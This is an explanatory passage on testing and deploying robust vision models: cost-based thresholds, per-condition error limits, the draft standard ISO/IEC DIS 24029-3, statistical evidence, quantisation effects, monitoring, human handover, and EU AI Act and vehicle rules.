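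Costs also differ between kinds of mistake. A search team loses far more by missing a person than by checking a rock. Let $q$ be the probability that a detected shape is a person, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_a$ the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the shape costs $q\,c_m$ on average, and reporting it costs $(1-q)\,c_a$. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

$$q>\frac{c_a}{c_a+c_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should report every shape with a probability above 1%. The AegisBench thresholds maximise F1, which doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is in practice, so a real team would probably choose lower ones, and the detectors might then rank differently. The rule also works only if the probabilities are accurate. If fog makes a detector give half-hidden people a probability of 0.1%, it will miss them even with a threshold of 1%.

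### Whether the best model is good enough

A model can have a low expected error and still perform very poorly in a rare condition. On the coast, noise adds only 0.011 to A's expected error, although A mislabels more than half of the noisy pictures. Buyers can guard against this by setting a maximum error for each condition that matters.

Suppose the limits are 0.50 in noise and 0.35 in fog. A and B meet only the fog limit and C meets only the noise limit, so no model passes both, even though every way of ranking them puts one of them first.

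The buyer can then look for a better model, add a fallback, or narrow the domain of use. If the buyer switched the camera off at night, noise would no longer be in the domain and A would pass.

### Steps from the domain of use to installation

In practice a buyer can work through these steps in order:

1. State the domain of use, including what lies outside it.
2. Estimate how often each condition occurs in that domain, and how severe it gets.
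3. Fix a limit for each condition, with reasons, before running any tests.
4. Test each corruption alone, then the combinations that will occur in use.
5. Repeat the tests on the model as shipped, in its compressed form and on its own hardware.
6. Keep checking the system against the same limits after installation.

ISO/IEC (2025) set out a similar sequence in DIS 24029-3, a draft international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks with statistical methods. The draft calls for test data that represent the domain but does not require frequency weights. The series has two published parts, an overview report (ISO/IEC, 2021) and a standard on mathematical proof (ISO/IEC, 2023). Voting on DIS 24029-3 closed in April 2026, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development, so its wording may change.

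In the draft's example of how to set the boundary of a domain, a company designs a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background talk and a poor microphone are inside the domain, so the recogniser has to cope with them. Austrian German is outside it, but the company can still test Austrian speech to warn users what to expect, without claiming to support it. The buyer of a coastal camera could similarly include fog with visibility down to 200 metres and exclude anything thicker.

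### Setting limits and showing that a model meets them

Under the draft, a team has to define its thresholds and justify them in writing at the start of a project. If it can't set a threshold yet, it has to set it during design, using a baseline measurement. The threshold must exist before the assessment. Otherwise, a team that liked model C could look at model C's error of 0.40 in fog and decide that 0.40 was acceptable.

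A good justification for a limit on the error rate starts from the consequences of an error. For instance, if a duty officer checks every label and has time to correct 35 in every 100 foggy pictures, that supports a limit of 0.35.

For one type of test, the draft treats a system as robust if its drop in performance is below the threshold. This rule has the same weakness as relative mCE. With a maximum drop of 0.05 in fog, only B would pass, even though it makes more errors in fog than A. The draft treats ordinary performance as a separate property, so a team that follows it also needs a limit on the error itself.

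The draft includes two measures that it recommends only for comparing models. The first, separability, estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision. One method does this by estimating how quickly the model's scores can change near a picture. Suppose the top label leads the next by 0.3, and a change of one unit in the picture can shrink that lead by at most 2. Then any change smaller than 0.15 leaves the label the same. But the figure of 2 comes from a sample of nearby pictures, so the true maximum may be higher.

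The second measure, curvature, describes how sharply the model's outputs bend as its inputs vary. In theory, a simpler shape makes the network less sensitive to its inputs. According to the draft, testers should use such methods to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness." The warning does not mention mCE, but the same reasoning applies, because a model with an mCE of 60% does better than the baseline but may still make far too many errors.

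A measured error just below the limit is weak evidence that a model meets it, because the test pictures are only a sample. A stricter rule requires the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. For C's measured error of 0.43 in noise, about 135 noisy pictures are enough to meet a limit of 0.50 under this rule. For A's measured error of 0.30 in fog, a limit of 0.35 requires about 230 foggy pictures.

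Strict error limits need many more test pictures. A model must get about 300 pictures in a row right to show an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. A detector that found all 337 people in AegisBench's HERIDAL test set would have shown only that its miss rate is below about 0.9%, even if each person counted as an independent test.

Testing more models against the same limit also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true error exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing every model on the same pictures makes the results less independent and lowers this figure, but the chosen model should still have to pass again on new pictures.

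Passing such a test can demonstrate statistically that a system keeps its performance, but proving it takes formal analysis, according to the 2023 ISO/IEC standard. A formal method starts with an exact mathematical description of the network and a requirement, for example that changing any one pixel of a particular picture never changes its label. It then produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. These methods can be hard to apply to large networks, so most of the evidence for a coastal camera will probably still come from test pictures.

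### Combinations and the shipped model

The draft requires testers to test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations." For the coastal camera, fog at night is a meaningful combination, but fog with desert dust is not. If a quarter of the foggy pictures were taken at night, the 8% in the frequency estimate splits into 6% with fog alone and 2% with both fog and noise. That 2% needs its own test and limit, because the buyer can't work out the error for fog and noise together from the separate errors for each.

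The model a buyer installs may also differ from the one on the leaderboard. To fit a large network onto a small device, engineers often quantise it, storing each of its internal numbers less precisely. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models Erol tested on blurred pictures, has about 7.6 billion of these internal numbers. They would fill about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the four-bit version needed less than 5.

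Erol also ran the uncompressed model and found that compression added three percentage points to its loss of accuracy under blur. On 100 pictures, this is a difference of three pictures, which could be due to chance. The test also ran on a desktop graphics card, so it could not detect effects of phone or robot hardware. Erol cites stronger evidence from a study of CLIP models by Bouguerra and colleagues, in which quantisation always changed reliability, in ways that depended on the pre-training data and the compression method. A buyer therefore can't assume that compression will affect two candidates equally.

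New hardware can change results even without compression. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Under the draft, testers should account for both lower precision and reordering, and check that the network still meets its thresholds. Testers can run the original and shipped versions on the same corrupted pictures and compare their errors image by image. If the errors differ, the shipped version's error has to meet the limit.

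### Monitoring in use

The draft requires the operator to collect representative data regularly after installation and test the system against the same thresholds. How often depends on the risk. A network that keeps learning needs tests on both its old and new data, since it may perform worse under conditions it used to handle.

Live pictures arrive without correct labels, so people have to label a sample. If they label 200 random pictures from the coastal camera in a month, about 16 will be foggy and 4 noisy. The full sample is large enough to reveal a large change in overall error, but the foggy and noisy groups are far too small to check the limits for fog and noise. The operator should label extra pictures from foggy and noisy periods and report their error rates separately.

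Some checks need no labels. The operator can add slight noise to a live picture and see whether the model's answer changes. Frequent changes are a warning sign, but this check can't find mistakes the model makes both with and without the noise.

The mix of conditions also needs monitoring. In one of the draft's examples, developers expect equal numbers of men and women to use a speech recogniser, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. The recogniser's overall performance may then differ from the test result, even though the model has not changed. Similarly, moving A from the coastal camera to the night camera would raise its expected error from 0.215 to 0.380.

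### Handing over to a person

A model that fails a limit may still be usable if the system recognises the difficult condition and passes the picture to a person. Suppose A runs on the coastal camera with a separate program that recognises 80% of noisy pictures, and the person who receives them has an error rate of 0.25. If the noisy pictures that the program misses are no harder than the rest, the error in noise becomes

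$$0.80\times0.25+0.20\times0.54=0.31.$$

This is well under the limit of 0.50. A already meets the limit in fog, so the whole system now passes both.

The person's workload depends mainly on false alarms. If the program also flags 5% of the pictures that are not noisy, the person receives about 65 out of 1,000 pictures a day, and 49 of those are false alarms. Someone who gets mostly unnecessary requests may start to answer them carelessly, and the error rate of 0.25 would then be too low. The buyer should measure the error rate under the expected workload.

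Handover to an operator fails if nothing triggers it. At the strongest low-light level, all three AegisBench detectors found nobody, and their output looked the same as it would over an empty hillside, so the operator would have had no reason to look again.

Using the model's own confidence as the trigger can fail in the same way. In Erol's test on general questions about pictures, the compressed Qwen model answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions correctly, but its confidence stayed at about 0.999. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 0.9 to a person would have caught almost none of the mistakes. The smaller SmolVLM2's confidence was far too low when it described pictures, so the same rule would have sent many good descriptions to a person. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer, which partly measure how natural the wording is, so another measure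 might work better.

A safer trigger measures the conditions directly, for example with a light meter, a visibility sensor or a program that checks image contrast, so it can work even when the model is confidently wrong. The trigger needs its own test and limit, and the draft standard allows an assessment to focus on this part of the system. The buyer also has to check that the person can see more than the model can and has enough time to act.

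### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment, border control and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings. Permitted ways to achieve this include backup and fail-safe plans.

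Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error and names no test suite. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the article does not expressly require providers to publish error rates for fog, noise or any other condition. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

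A provider can't avoid the duty by adding a person to check the results. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

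The regulation cites the late preparation of harmonised technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the corresponding legal duty. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request.

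Work on the robustness standard is at an early stage:

- In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, announced an exceptional measure to speed up their work on AI.
- Comments on a combined draft for accuracy and robustness closed in January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute.
- In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the main European AI standards, which included a published one on quality management but none on robustness, either published or in development.
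- The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows a new project on robustness that began on 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same starting date for a separate part on accuracy.

The standards committee therefore seems to have split the combined draft in two and started again, 16 months before the first legal deadline. Without a harmonised standard, providers must justify their own choice of an "appropriate" level. DIS 24029-3 could help them with the method, but it also leaves the choice of numbers to them.

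### Road vehicles

For carmakers, detailed duties on robustness have to come from vehicle law rather than Article 15 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines give lane assistance as an example of a safety component. But only a few articles of the Act apply directly to vehicles, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15 is not one of them.

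UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is an example of such a rule. The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, not switching on or returning control to the driver. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre that minimises the risk, normally at least ten seconds after the request.

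At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 170 metres in ten seconds, so its detector must keep working for some time in the fog that triggered the request. To meet this requirement, a carmaker has to show that the car can recognise the fog and stay safe until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre ends. Showing that its detector ranks above a competitor's isn't enough.

### Why buyers should still use rankings

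To test a model properly, engineers have to compress the network, install it on the device and run it on labelled pictures from the site. A buyer with 50 candidates can rarely do this for all of them, but can use published results to narrow the list to three or four with almost no work.

The safest way to shorten the list is to drop any model that does worse than another in every relevant condition. B is worse than A in all three, so the buyer can reject B without estimating any frequencies or costs. A and C must both stay, because each is better than the other in one condition. If two models differ only slightly, the buyer should keep both unless the evidence clearly separates them, which rank intervals can help the buyer judge.

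Shortening the list by overall score is riskier, because it can remove a model that handles one condition especially well. MallaNet scores far below Barnamala overall but reads noisy characters better, so a buyer who expects noisy scans should check the ranking for noise before dropping any model. The published order may also not hold at the deployment site, which is a reason to keep several candidates.

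Comparisons can also reveal a condition that no available model handles. All three AegisBench detectors failed in the strongest low light, so a search team that works after sunset would gain little from choosing among them. The team would do better to try a thermal camera or a searchlight, and it can learn this from published results before buying anything.
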